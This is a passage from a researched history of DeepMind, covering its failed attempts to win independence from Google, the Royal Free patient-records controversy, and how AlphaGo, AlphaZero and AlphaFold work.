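Their everyday software was separate for longer. For more than two years after the sale, DeepMind kept writing its research code with Torch7, an open-source library that Google did not control. Kavukcuoglu (2016) announced the change in *DeepMind moves to TensorFlow*, writing in a passage quoted by VentureBeat that TensorFlow would let DeepMind work at a much larger scale. About a year later, the whole research organisation had switched, and many of its models were learning faster. DeepMind had also built its own library, Sonnet, on top of TensorFlow, as its *Open sourcing Sonnet* explains.

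The evidence from these years points more clearly to distance between the laboratories than to rivalry, though Gizmodo's report on the 2023 merger, *Call Me 'DeepBrain'*, calls them rivals. They were thousands of miles apart and had different specialities. *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) also reports that DeepMind operated largely independently of Google until shortly before late 2023. Sharing Brain's tools gave DeepMind access to computing on Google's scale, but made it more dependent on Google while its founders were trying to secure its independence.

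## DeepMind's attempts to become independent, 2015 to 2021

Between 2015 and 2021, DeepMind's founders tried to persuade Google to accept a new legal structure that would limit its control over their technology. The effort, code-named Project Mario, went through several versions and produced two term sheets, which are usually non-binding outlines of a deal. The talks ended in April 2021, and DeepMind still belonged to Alphabet.

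The founders already had the conditions from the 2014 sale, reportedly including an ethics board with control of any AGI DeepMind might build. They kept asking for more, which suggests they didn't think those conditions were enough.

Most of the detail about the negotiation comes from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby. Hassabis had refused Hodson's requests for an interview, but he talked to Mallaby for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The conversations began in late 2022, according to a review by the business data company Beauhurst, so Hassabis was describing a negotiation he had already lost. This access makes Mallaby a very good source on what Hassabis wanted, but a less certain one on whether he was right. The Critic,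 a British magazine that disliked the book, found a rare note of scepticism in Suleyman's dismay at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees.

### A board of nine

Page and Brin announced Alphabet, Google's new holding company, in August 2015, a few days before the ethics board's only known meeting, which was held at SpaceX. DeepMind now had a natural place as a separate company under Alphabet instead of a part of Google. In Mallaby's account, the negotiation started with an offer to make DeepMind one of Alphabet's "bets" under a 3-3-3 board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from outside.

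If such a board decided by simple majority, a proposal would need five of the nine votes. If Alphabet wanted to sell a DeepMind system to an army and DeepMind's three members objected, Alphabet would need two of the three outsiders to agree. DeepMind would also need two of them to do something Alphabet opposed. The outsiders would therefore settle every dispute between the two companies. But they would lose by six votes to three whenever the companies agreed, so the board would protect the public only when DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed about what was dangerous.

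A second weakness was that DeepMind would still have been a subsidiary, with Alphabet holding all of the shareholders' votes. In Britain, where DeepMind is registered, anyone with more than half of the votes can normally dismiss a director, and three quarters are enough to rewrite most of a company's rules. Alphabet could have promised by contract not to use these powers against the board, but someone other than Alphabet would have needed the right to enforce that contract.

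The two sides got as far as a term sheet in 2016. Pichai, who was running Google by then, objected that AI was central to Google's business, and other executives agreed. People familiar with the effort have said that Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's chief financial officer, was among the opponents, and that executives contrasted DeepMind with Alphabet's driverless car project. The car project, now called Waymo, could expect to sell rides to the public and technology to other companies, while DeepMind's only customer was Google.

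Pichai's objection was reasonable but weaker than it seems. AI was becoming central to Google in 2016, when the company was moving Translate to neural networks, but Google Brain had done that work. Google would still have had a large AI laboratory if DeepMind had left. Hodson reports that DeepMind charged Alphabet's companies £54 million for its services in 2017, and quotes insiders who thought DeepMind exaggerated the most famous one, a system for cooling data centres. Google mainly stood to lose whatever DeepMind might invent later, and the founders wanted outside control because of those same possible inventions.

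Alphabet did count DeepMind among its Other Bets in its accounts, as if the offer had gone through. The label gave outsiders no votes.

### Looking for other money

To leave Google, DeepMind would have needed another source of funding. Mallaby reports a plan to raise $5 billion from outside investors and an offer of $1 billion from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. In 2022, Hoffman and the DeepMind co-founder Suleyman started Inflection AI, which made a chatbot.

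Five billion dollars would have covered almost 14 years of losses at DeepMind's 2017 rate of £282 million (roughly $360 million) a year, but less than eight at its 2019 rate of £477 million (about $660 million). Hoffman's share alone might have kept the laboratory going for two or three years. An independent DeepMind would also have had to pay market prices for computing power and find customers other than Google.

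But Alphabet owned all of DeepMind, so nobody could invest in a separate company until Alphabet agreed to create one. Hoffman's offer showed that there was a willing buyer but gave Alphabet no reason to sell.

DeepMind also tried to make money in the financial markets. In December 2015, a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, came to London to discuss using AI for trading. The venture appears as DeepTick in notes from a later meeting. According to people who knew about the talks, Hassabis told the visitors that DeepMind was like the Apollo programme and would first solve intelligence and then everything else, and one person present found the discussion of markets that followed "grubby".

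DeepMind eventually continued the trading project without BlackRock. More than 20 researchers and engineers worked on it, and in simulations their system sometimes did better than the market. But former employees have said that real markets proved difficult and that Hassabis was more interested in other things. DeepMind closed the project without launching a product.

Successful trading could have helped the case for independence, because Porat's side kept pointing out that DeepMind had only one customer, and a trading company doesn't need customers. But the profits would have belonged to Alphabet until the two separated. It is unclear how much Hassabis was counting on trading to fund DeepMind's independence, since he let other projects take priority.

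### The global interest company

In June 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff about their next, more ambitious plan, which was to turn the laboratory into a "global interest company". People familiar with a staff retreat in Scotland that year say the leaders spoke there of breaking away from Google. They had no final agreement with Google at the time. The announcement may have put some pressure on Google, since hundreds of researchers now expected the change, but it also meant the founders would have to explain themselves if it didn't happen.

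In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, published as *Getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Suleyman described the "global interest company" the founders had in mind. British law has no such category, and the company would legally have been limited by guarantee, as many British charities and clubs are. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and they promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if it fails. DeepMind's charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for the development of AGI, and the company could have spent much of its income on scientific and social projects.

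Nobody could have taken over DeepMind by buying it, because it would have had no shares. Its members would still have had votes, including the power to remove directors, so control would have depended on who the members were. If Alphabet had been the only member, it would have had nearly as much control as before. If most of the members, or most of the directors they chose, had come from outside, they could have vetoed almost anything, including a new system, a sale to an army, or a budget that left the safety researchers short of money.

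Suleyman also told Wiblin that the law would have required the company to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions. This would have offered limited protection, because a board can consider people's interests and then decide against them. Directors of ordinary British companies must already have regard to their employees, the community and the environment while they pursue the success of the business. The safety mission would probably have mattered more, because directors who released something dangerous would have been acting against the company's stated purpose, and a member could have objected on those grounds.

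Google would not have given up DeepMind's inventions, so the founders proposed a licensing agreement, under which DeepMind would own its technology and Google would have permission to use it on agreed terms. DeepMind could have kept supplying Google with, for example, a system that saved battery life on phones, while its own board decided what to do with more powerful technology.

The board's veto power would then have depended on the licence's wording. A licence to everything DeepMind made, including future inventions, would have left the directors very little to refuse. They could have withheld AGI only if the licence excluded it, which would have required both companies to agree on a definition of AGI. A narrower licence would have been safer for the directors but much less attractive to Google, which was being asked to give up a company it already owned in exchange for permission to use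 some of its products.

### The second term sheet and the end of the talks

In 2018, the negotiators produced a second term sheet, which provided for $15 billion over ten years. The average of $1.5 billion a year was more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019. DeepMind could have grown considerably without other backers, but it would have depended on the money continuing to arrive. A funder that pays most of a laboratory's costs has influence over it even without a board seat, unless the contract requires the funder to keep paying for work it dislikes.

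This deal also collapsed, and in 2019 the founders lost influence inside the company. DeepMind removed Suleyman from his management role that year after employees complained about how he treated them, and he later apologised for driving people too hard. He moved to his policy job at Google at the end of the year. According to a review of Mallaby's history, posted on the internet forum LessWrong, Suleyman pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board but lacked the political skill to get one.

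Suleyman's commitment to outside control also had limits. Hodson reports that he scoffed when a member of DeepMind's health review panel asked for the powers of a company director. DeepMind said it did not recall the incident.

Page stepped down as chief executive of Alphabet in December 2019, and Pichai replaced him. This probably mattered more for the negotiation than the earlier change. Page sympathised with DeepMind, and Hodson had written that year that he was "the closest thing that Hassabis has to a boss". Page's father was a computer scientist who had studied neural networks, and Page once said he had built Google only in order to found an AI company. Hassabis now needed Pichai, who had objected to the first deal, to agree to his new one.

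DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over, and Parmy Olson reported the news in the Wall Street Journal the next month. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), which is based on her article, says the founders had suggested a nonprofit legal structure because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. According to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (2021), the options had also included separating only part of the company.

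The founders got a committee inside Google, the Advanced Technology Review Council, which would review DeepMind's work and was made up mostly of senior Google executives. The Journal's report did not mention the older ethics board. DeepMind told The Verge that "of course" it had explored different structures over the years, and that it was proud to have both "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

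The statement was probably true in a limited sense, since DeepMind chose its own research and ran its own offices. But the founders had been asking for the ability to refuse Alphabet.

### Why Google would not let go

In spring 2019, Google announced an outside advisory council on AI and cancelled it about a week later, after a dispute over one member's views. Suleyman told Wiblin that Alphabet's leaders then "got cold feet" because they expected the same trouble from a global interest company.

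The advisory council's embarrassing end may well have made things worse, but it can't be the whole explanation. Pichai had objected to DeepMind's independence three years earlier, and executives had argued even then that AI was too important to let go. The council was also a poor comparison for a board with independent directors. Its members could only give advice, and they saw only what Google chose to show them. Directors have legal powers and duties, which make it harder for them to quit after a week and allow them to refuse what the parent company wants. If Alphabet's leaders distrusted independent directors, the risk of such a refusal was a better reason than the way the council ended.

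Google's commercial interest fits the dates better. Google had little reason to fund a nonprofit that could turn down profitable uses of its technology. This interest appears in the objections to the 2016 term sheet and again in the 2021 reply about money. It grew between those years because DeepMind was losing more money, which left Google more to recover, and AI was spreading through Google's products.

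Google discussed the idea for longer than commercial interest explains, and it had other reasons to want the founders' goodwill. Hodson writes that the loyalty of DeepMind's researchers gave Hassabis considerable power, since many felt closer to him than to Google and could have left for Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's discoveries also helped him, because they brought Google favourable publicity when it was facing criticism over privacy and false news. The founders had a reason to stay as long as the talks continued, which would explain the length of the negotiation even if nobody at Google planned it that way.

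If the founders had left, they would have lost DeepMind's patents, code and access to Google's computers. Their contracts also included payments for staying. Hodson estimates that Hassabis's shares from the sale were worth around £100 million, and reports, from a single source, that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their payments. Researchers could quit, but they would have had to start again at a company that didn't yet exist.

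Google wanted to keep DeepMind for commercial reasons and could do so because it owned nearly everything the founders would have needed to become independent. The time for the founders to get an enforceable veto was before the sale, when Facebook was also bidding, because afterwards they could only ask for one. Suleyman said "Naturally, power doesn't want that" when he told Wiblin about his ten years of trying to bring in outside oversight.

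### Hassabis's verdict

Hassabis came to a different conclusion, telling Mallaby that safety "isn't about governance structures". On this view, a board can't do much for safety if nobody listens to it or if the people building the technology are careless. It is better for people who care about the risks to be present when the company makes decisions, and for its leaders to trust them.

A good deal of evidence supports this. The ethics board, the only structure the founders completed, seems to have achieved almost nothing, although Hodson's source thought its legal powers were strong. OpenAI had the kind of nonprofit board that DeepMind's founders wanted. When that board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

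Staying inside Google also widened Hassabis's influence. After the 2023 merger, he ran the laboratory that built all of Google's main models. If DeepMind had separated, its board would have had no authority over Google Brain, and Google might have built the same systems without him.

Still, Hassabis had spent years seeking the structures he now thinks unimportant, and he changed his mind after failing to get them. That failure gave him an obvious reason to decide they didn't matter. Founders who have no outside control to offer often make the same argument. Suleyman made it for Inflection in 2023, when he said the company could put safety at the forefront because it was "at the table" when the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies.

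Hassabis also seems to have been reluctant to make binding commitments. Around 2019, according to four people familiar with the episode, OpenAI's leaders proposed that if either laboratory came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together, so that neither would cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred that DeepMind continue alone. He may have had good reason to distrust OpenAI, and a rival may have had equally good reason to distrust him, but such distrust is the usual reason for putting an agreement in writing.

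Trust binds nobody, so if Pichai overruled Hassabis on a question of safety, Hassabis could argue, resign or complain in public, but he couldn't stop him. His influence also depended on his job and on who else was in charge. It had survived Page's departure, and in some ways it grew under Pichai, who put him in charge of the merged laboratory in 2023. In August 2026, Hassabis became chair and his successor, Kavukcuoglu, began reporting directly to Pichai, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes. Some employees in London wondered whether Google would eventually phase Hassabis out, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026).

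In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) reports a gentler account from two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out and that he had been handing over his duties for about a year. If so, his argument has almost the same problem. Three outside directors would have kept their veto when he chose to do something else, while his seat at the table depended on his own position and his interest in keeping it.

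## DeepMind Health and the Royal Free patient records, 2015 to 2023

While DeepMind's founders were negotiating over future AGI, the company already held the medical records of about 1.6 million people. In February 2016 it announced a health division, DeepMind Health, led by Suleyman. The division might have earned some of the income that an independent DeepMind would need. Its first product was Streams, a phone app that warned hospital staff about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that affects up to 15% of adults admitted to British hospitals.

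### What Streams did

Kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood, so a rising level suggests that they are failing. In 2014, the National Health Service (NHS) told its hospitals to adopt a standard formula that compares each new blood test with the patient's earlier ones. If a patient's typical result over the past year was 80 micromoles per litre and the latest is 168, the ratio is 168 / 80 = 2.1. A ratio of 1.5 or more triggers an alert, and 2.1 falls in the second of three stages of severity.

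Streams applied this formula and sent the alert to a specialist's phone, along with the patient's earlier results and diagnoses. Staff had previously collected that information from several computer systems. The formula did not use machine learning, which was DeepMind's specialty.

In October 2015, DeepMind told an NHS research ethics committee that the formula missed some cases and misjudged others, and proposed a better system that would apply machine learning to patient data. The committee approved the project, but DeepMind says it never went ahead, according to *Prismall v Google UK* (2023). This High Court judgment by Heather Williams contains the most detailed public account of what happened to the records.

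### Why DeepMind received 1.6 million records

Doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which ran three hospitals, approached DeepMind in July 2015. The trust was already sending patient data to University College London for an earlier kidney project, and decided that redirecting this feed would be easier than building a new one. From October 2015, DeepMind's servers received a message whenever a patient was admitted, moved, tested or discharged. A message could include the patient's name, address and test results, and sometimes a clinician's notes. The trust also sent up to four years of older records. Nobody told the patients or gave them a chance to opt out.

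There were practical reasons to send so much data. A hospital can't know in advance whose kidneys will fail, the formula needs old results, and a doctor responding to an alert needs the patient's history. But the formula uses only creatinine results from about the past year. In *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), the legal scholar Julia Powles and the journalist Hal Hodson pointed out that the records included people who had never had the blood test, had left the hospital for good or had died.

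The contract also extended well beyond kidney care. Google UK and the trust signed it on 29 September 2015 for a project called Patient Rescue, which could support diagnosis and treatment "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". A non-binding memorandum in January 2016 described a broad partnership in which the Royal Free would be a main site for developing future projects. Google and DeepMind say they used the data only for the Streams app, and nobody has shown otherwise, but the quantity of data fits the contract's broad scope much better than the app's needs.

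### The argument about direct care

DeepMind did not say in its February 2016 announcement how many records it held. Hodson revealed the scale in New Scientist that April, and the campaign group medConfidential complained to regulators in June.

The legal dispute was about whether Streams counted as "direct care". A surgeon can pass a patient's notes to a nurse without asking, because a patient who accepts treatment implicitly agrees to that sharing. The trust and DeepMind relied on the same implied consent for Streams. Powles and Hodson replied that most of the patients would never need treatment for a kidney injury. If the possibility of needing it was enough, they argued, DeepMind could hold the records of everyone in the NHS.

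DeepMind and the trust replied in a joint statement that the paper contained serious errors and treated an ordinary arrangement as unprecedented. They said every hospital uses software to give its staff access to current and past records. This is a good point about an app in daily use, since a hospital's record system also holds data on people who never come back. It is less convincing for the roughly 16 months that DeepMind held the records before the Royal Free began using Streams to treat patients in February 2017.

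The trust was testing the app for much of that time. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the health service on confidentiality, accepted that testing was necessary but not that it was direct care. She had told the trust and the data protection regulator this by the end of 2016, and she repeated it in a February 2017 letter that Sky News later made public. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* reports that the trust said it had used real data to make sure Streams was safe.

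The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, agreed with Caldicott in July 2017. It found that the trust had broken four of the eight principles of the Data Protection Act, including those requiring fair and lawful use and forbidding excessive data. Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, said in the office's *Royal Free* (2017) that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information.

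Google and DeepMind later argued that the regulator had misunderstood the tests. Clinicians had compared the app's alerts with their own diagnoses for only 200 to 300 patients, according to a doctor who helped develop Streams, and DeepMind had used invented records for the earlier stages. But all 1.6 million records were in the system during those tests, and the Act counted holding data as processing it, so the regulator's account and the companies' can both be true. Although testing on so few patients makes the intrusion look less serious, it is then harder to explain why DeepMind needed the other records so early.

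### Why the regulator held the hospital responsible

Under the Act, a data controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a data processor handles data on the controller's instructions. The regulator could hold only controllers responsible for breaking the principles. Denham concluded that the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind its processor, so she ruled against the trust.

Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was a joint controller because it was using expertise the hospital lacked to choose how to store and structure the data, and because the 2015 agreement did little to limit it to the hospital's instructions. They compared DeepMind with a company that tracks cars for a rental firm. The rental firm decides the purpose, which is to get its cars back, but the regulator's guidance treated the tracking company as more than a processor because it chose what data to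 collect and how to analyse it.

Lawyers at Allen & Overy called DeepMind's involvement largely "a red herring" in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*. They argued that the trust would have broken most of the same rules if it had built and tested Streams alone. This is probably right about consent and notice, but it leaves out the contract Google UK had signed, which allowed far more than the kidney app.

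The regulator did not fine the trust. It could have imposed up to £500,000, but only for a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Instead, the trust promised to find a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and pay for an outside audit. It could keep using Streams in the meantime. The audit, by the law firm Linklaters, concluded in May 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence. The National Data Guardian (2018) disagreed, again arguing that testing was not direct care.

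DeepMind accepted some of the blame, although the ruling had not faulted it. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017), Suleyman and his colleague Dominic King wrote that they had underestimated the rules on patient data and built Streams for clinicians without making themselves accountable to patients. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. DeepMind had replaced the 2015 agreement with a more detailed one in November 2016, and it published its later NHS contracts.

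### Whether Streams helped patients

Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019), a team that included Suleyman and other DeepMind staff, tested Streams in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management*. They studied emergency patients at the Royal Free Hospital before the app arrived (May 2016 to January 2017) and after (May to September 2017). The comparison site was Barnet Hospital, which was in the same trust but did not have Streams. The main question was whether more patients left hospital with their creatinine back to within 120% of its normal level.

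The researchers found no sudden improvement in recovery. The odds of recovery after the change were 1.03 times the odds before, with a plausible range from 0.56 to 1.87, so the researchers could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction. Recovery rates at the Royal Free began to rise over time, but the trend was not clearly different from Barnet's. They also found no convincing change in deaths.

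The hospital did get better at noticing the condition:

| Measure at the Royal Free Hospital | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injuries that staff did not recognise | 12.4% | 3.3% | Yes |
| Median time to treatment, harmful drugs | 207.5 minutes | 145 minutes | Yes, narrowly |
| Median time to treatment, infection or fluid loss | 114 minutes | 100 minutes | No |
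| Median time to treatment, blocked urinary tract | 268 minutes | 224 minutes | No |
| Median time to kidney recovery | 2 days | 3 days | No |

A specialist typically reviewed an alert within 11.5 minutes. But the hospital had introduced a specialist response team and a treatment protocol along with the app, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from Streams. It also doesn't compare recognition and treatment times with those at Barnet. Connell and colleagues suggest that the kidney damage may often have happened before patients reached hospital, in which case a faster alert could not have changed much.

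DeepMind's work with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London contrasts with the Royal Free project. Moorfields removed patients' names from about a million eye scans before sharing them, and the partners obtained research approval and announced the project in 2016. Nature Medicine published the results in August 2018. One neural network marked the tissues in a three-dimensional scan of the retina, and a second used that map to recommend how urgently the patient should see a specialist. On scans from 997 patients, the system made the wrong referral decision 5.5% of the time. The two best of eight clinicians, who could also see other images and the patients' notes, were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time.

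That was a test on past scans, which is easier than running a clinic. The project that used AI had a clearer legal basis than Streams, which used no AI and caused the scandal. DeepMind followed the established approval process for research with anonymised data. For Streams, it claimed to be part of the patients' care and avoided that process.

### The reviewers and the move to Google

DeepMind Health had outside oversight from the start, and it was much more open than the secret ethics board. Its Independent Review Panel had nine named, unpaid members, including the former MP Julian Huppert and Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. They could question staff, read contracts, commission outside experts and publish their criticisms, but they could not stop a project.

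The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel concluded in its first report (2017) that DeepMind, as a data processor, had not broken data protection law. It criticised the original agreement as unclear and the company for failing to involve the public. A security review the panel commissioned found only minor weaknesses. In its second report, in June 2018, the panel asked how DeepMind Health could keep its promises if Alphabet later told it to do something else.

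In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google Health, a new division of Google, and that its review panel would close. It said the panel had been designed for a British organisation and was unlikely to suit a global one. The reviewers could object to these decisions but had no vote on them. The transfer took effect in September 2019.

Powles and Hodson noted that DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to link the hospital's records with "Google accounts, products or services". Powles said the transfer broke that promise. The company replied that the hospitals still controlled their data and that none of it would move without their consent. The hospitals did have a choice. Most of DeepMind's NHS partners, including the Royal Free, signed new contracts with Google, but the trust in Yeovil did not.

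There is no public evidence that Google combined the records with anyone's Google account or used them for advertising, so in that respect it may have kept its promise. But the promise also covered Google's products, and Streams had now become one. DeepMind's separation from Google had been weak from the beginning, because Google UK had signed the first contract, which described DeepMind as a group within Google UK. Powles and Hodson had warned in 2017 that the promise had little or no basis in the agreements. Patients who had relied on the promise could not veto the new contracts.

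### The end of Streams and the lawsuit

The Royal Free stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury in about November 2019, two months after Google took over. The app had produced an estimated 52,000 alerts. Google said in August 2021 that it would withdraw Streams, and the trust had stopped using it altogether by 31 January 2023.

Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million patients. He filed a data protection claim in September 2021 but dropped it after the Supreme Court rejected a similar mass claim against Google. In April 2022, he sued again, for misuse of private information.

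English law lets one person sue on behalf of a whole group only if everyone has "the same interest". Prismall's lawyers could therefore claim only what every patient was owed, regardless of individual circumstances. The court had to consider the weakest possible case, a patient who had visited the hospital once for nothing sensitive, had suffered no distress and had already made the visit public. Williams ruled in May 2023 that this patient had no realistic prospect of winning more than trivial damages, or of winning at all, and threw out the claim.

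The Court of Appeal upheld the decision on 11 December 2024, saying that a group claim of this kind was "always going to be very difficult to bring" (quoted by Prismall's barristers, Pitt-Payne and Kosmin, 2024). Neither court ruled that the transfer had been lawful. Williams expressly left open whether some patients could have won by bringing separate cases.

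## AlphaGo, AlphaFold and what DeepMind cost, 2016 to 2026

In March 2016, a month after DeepMind announced its health division, its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Less than five years later, AlphaFold largely solved a problem that biologists had worked on for half a century. Neither earned much money directly, but both helped DeepMind attract researchers whom Facebook and Apple also wanted, gave Alphabet a reason to keep funding it, and supported DeepMind's claim to be a science laboratory while an advertising company owned it.

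### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can check every continuation. Chess programs had dealt with this problem by scoring positions with a formula based partly on counting pieces. Nobody had found a good formula for Go, where a stone's value depends on the rest of the board.

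AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described the method in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*:

1. **Policy network.** DeepMind trained a network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the next move. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of this network played against older versions of itself. Reinforcement learning made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The copy came to win 80% of its games against the original.
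3. **Value network.** The improved copy played 30 million more games, and a second network learned to predict the winner from a single position in each. Using only one position per game mattered, because neighbouring positions are almost identical and share a result. When the researchers used whole human games, the network memorised outcomes and judged new positions badly.
4. **Tree search.** During a match, AlphaGo used these networks to explore possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones.

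At each step of the search, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest value of

average result so far + P × √(all tries) / (1 + tries of this move).

P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and results run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. (DeepMind multiplied the second part by a constant, left out here.) Suppose AlphaGo has made 100 tries from a position. It has tried move A 99 times, with an average result of 0.20 and a P of 0.6, and move B once, with a result of −0.10 and a P of 0.1. The scores are

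A: 0.20 + 0.6 × 10 / 100 = 0.26

B: −0.10 + 0.1 × 10 / 2 = 0.40.

AlphaGo therefore tries B again, although it looks worse. If the average stays at −0.10, B's score falls to about 0.24 and the search returns to A.

When its search reached a new position, AlphaGo used a faster, cruder policy to play the game out from there. It averaged the result with the value network's estimate of the position, then used the average to update its estimate of every move that had led there. When the search time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

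AlphaGo's search worked better with the network trained to imitate people than with the stronger version trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a wider range of good moves. The program that beat Lee therefore still relied a good deal on what it had learned from human players.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol, a much stronger player with 18 international titles, lost 4–1. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37, which its policy network estimated a person would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Lee won the fourth game after playing an equally unlikely move, which AlphaGo answered badly.

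DeepMind said that more than 200 million people watched the match, and Sergey Brin came to Seoul for the third game. The attention was valuable to DeepMind, which was negotiating its first term sheet with Alphabet that year. But it probably also made independence harder to get, because Alphabet had more reason to keep a famous laboratory.

### What AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used no human games and no quick playouts, and combined the policy and value networks into one. AlphaZero, which followed that December, also dropped the tricks that suited only Go, such as training on rotated and mirrored boards. Given only the rules, it learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method.

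A network that starts with random weights plays itself, running a search before each move. The search usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess, so the network is trained to match the search's choices. If the network gives a move a 10% probability but the search uses 40% of its tries on that move, training raises the probability towards 40%. The network also learns to predict the winner of each game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

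In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then a leading program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million. Its training method no longer depended on human expertise but relied heavily on Google's hardware. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training, using 5,000 of Google's TPUs to generate games. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate as many.

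AlphaZero came much closer to a general way of learning than the Atari program did, but it needed a separately trained network for each game, as well as exact rules, unlimited practice and a clear winner. Superhuman programs can still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, an open-source program built on similar methods. The opponent was poor at ordinary Go but won by using a pattern of encircled stones that KataGo misjudged, and human amateurs could learn to do the same.

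### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 main kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2020 scientists had determined about 170,000 shapes, but they knew the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

Predicting protein structures suited DeepMind because the predictions could be scored. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP give competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes its successor, which used a new design.

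AlphaFold 2 starts with the protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species. These contain clues about which parts touch. Suppose position 20 usually has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one. If the charges are reversed together in some species, the two positions are probably close in the folded protein, because a change in only one would have weakened the attraction between them. AlphaFold 2 can also use the known shapes of similar proteins.

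The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another covering every pair of positions, and updates both with attention, the central component of Google's transformer. It also compares positions three at a time. If position 20 is 5 units from position 85, and position 85 is 6 units from position 140, then positions 20 and 140 can't be more than 11 units apart. A final part of the network places each amino acid in three dimensions. AlphaFold then feeds its answer back through the network to refine it, and gives each position a confidence score from 0 to 100.

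CASP's main measure averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly less than the width of a carbon atom. A prediction with percentages of 80, 92, 98 and 100 would score 92.5. At CASP14, in November 2020, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and CASP's organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results. AlphaFold's median error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington came second in the overall ranking.

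DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predictions in July 2021. It began with about 350,000 proteins, including nearly all human ones, and grew to more than 200 million within a year. In 2024, Hassabis and AlphaFold's leader, John Jumper, shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Baker received the other half for designing new proteins. (A competitor hired Jumper away in June 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).)

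The prize is good evidence that AlphaFold was real science and not just publicity. AlphaFold depended on decades of largely public work, since it learned from protein structures that other laboratories had measured and shared.

AlphaFold's predictions still do not replace experimental measurements. Accuracy falls sharply when AlphaFold finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. It usually gives one shape, although many proteins move between several and some parts have no fixed shape. In the first set of predictions for human proteins, only 58% of positions had a confident prediction. AlphaFold 2 was also unreliable at predicting the effects of single mutations, and it left out the drug molecules that might attach to a protein. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data and found that about 10% of the most confident predictions had errors large enough to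 make the affected parts useless for detailed work such as drug design.

### Genomes, hurricanes and drugs

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced in May 2024, extended AlphaFold's predictions to DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. Only about 2% of human DNA contains instructions for proteins, and much of the rest affects when and where genes are active. AlphaGenome, announced in June 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements, such as how active a gene is in a particular tissue. A researcher can run it with and without a mutation and compare the results. It matched or beat the best specialised models in 24 of 26 tests of predicting a mutation's effects. But its predictions are less reliable when the DNA affecting a gene is more than about 100,000 letters away from it, and DeepMind did not design it to predict a person's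 health.

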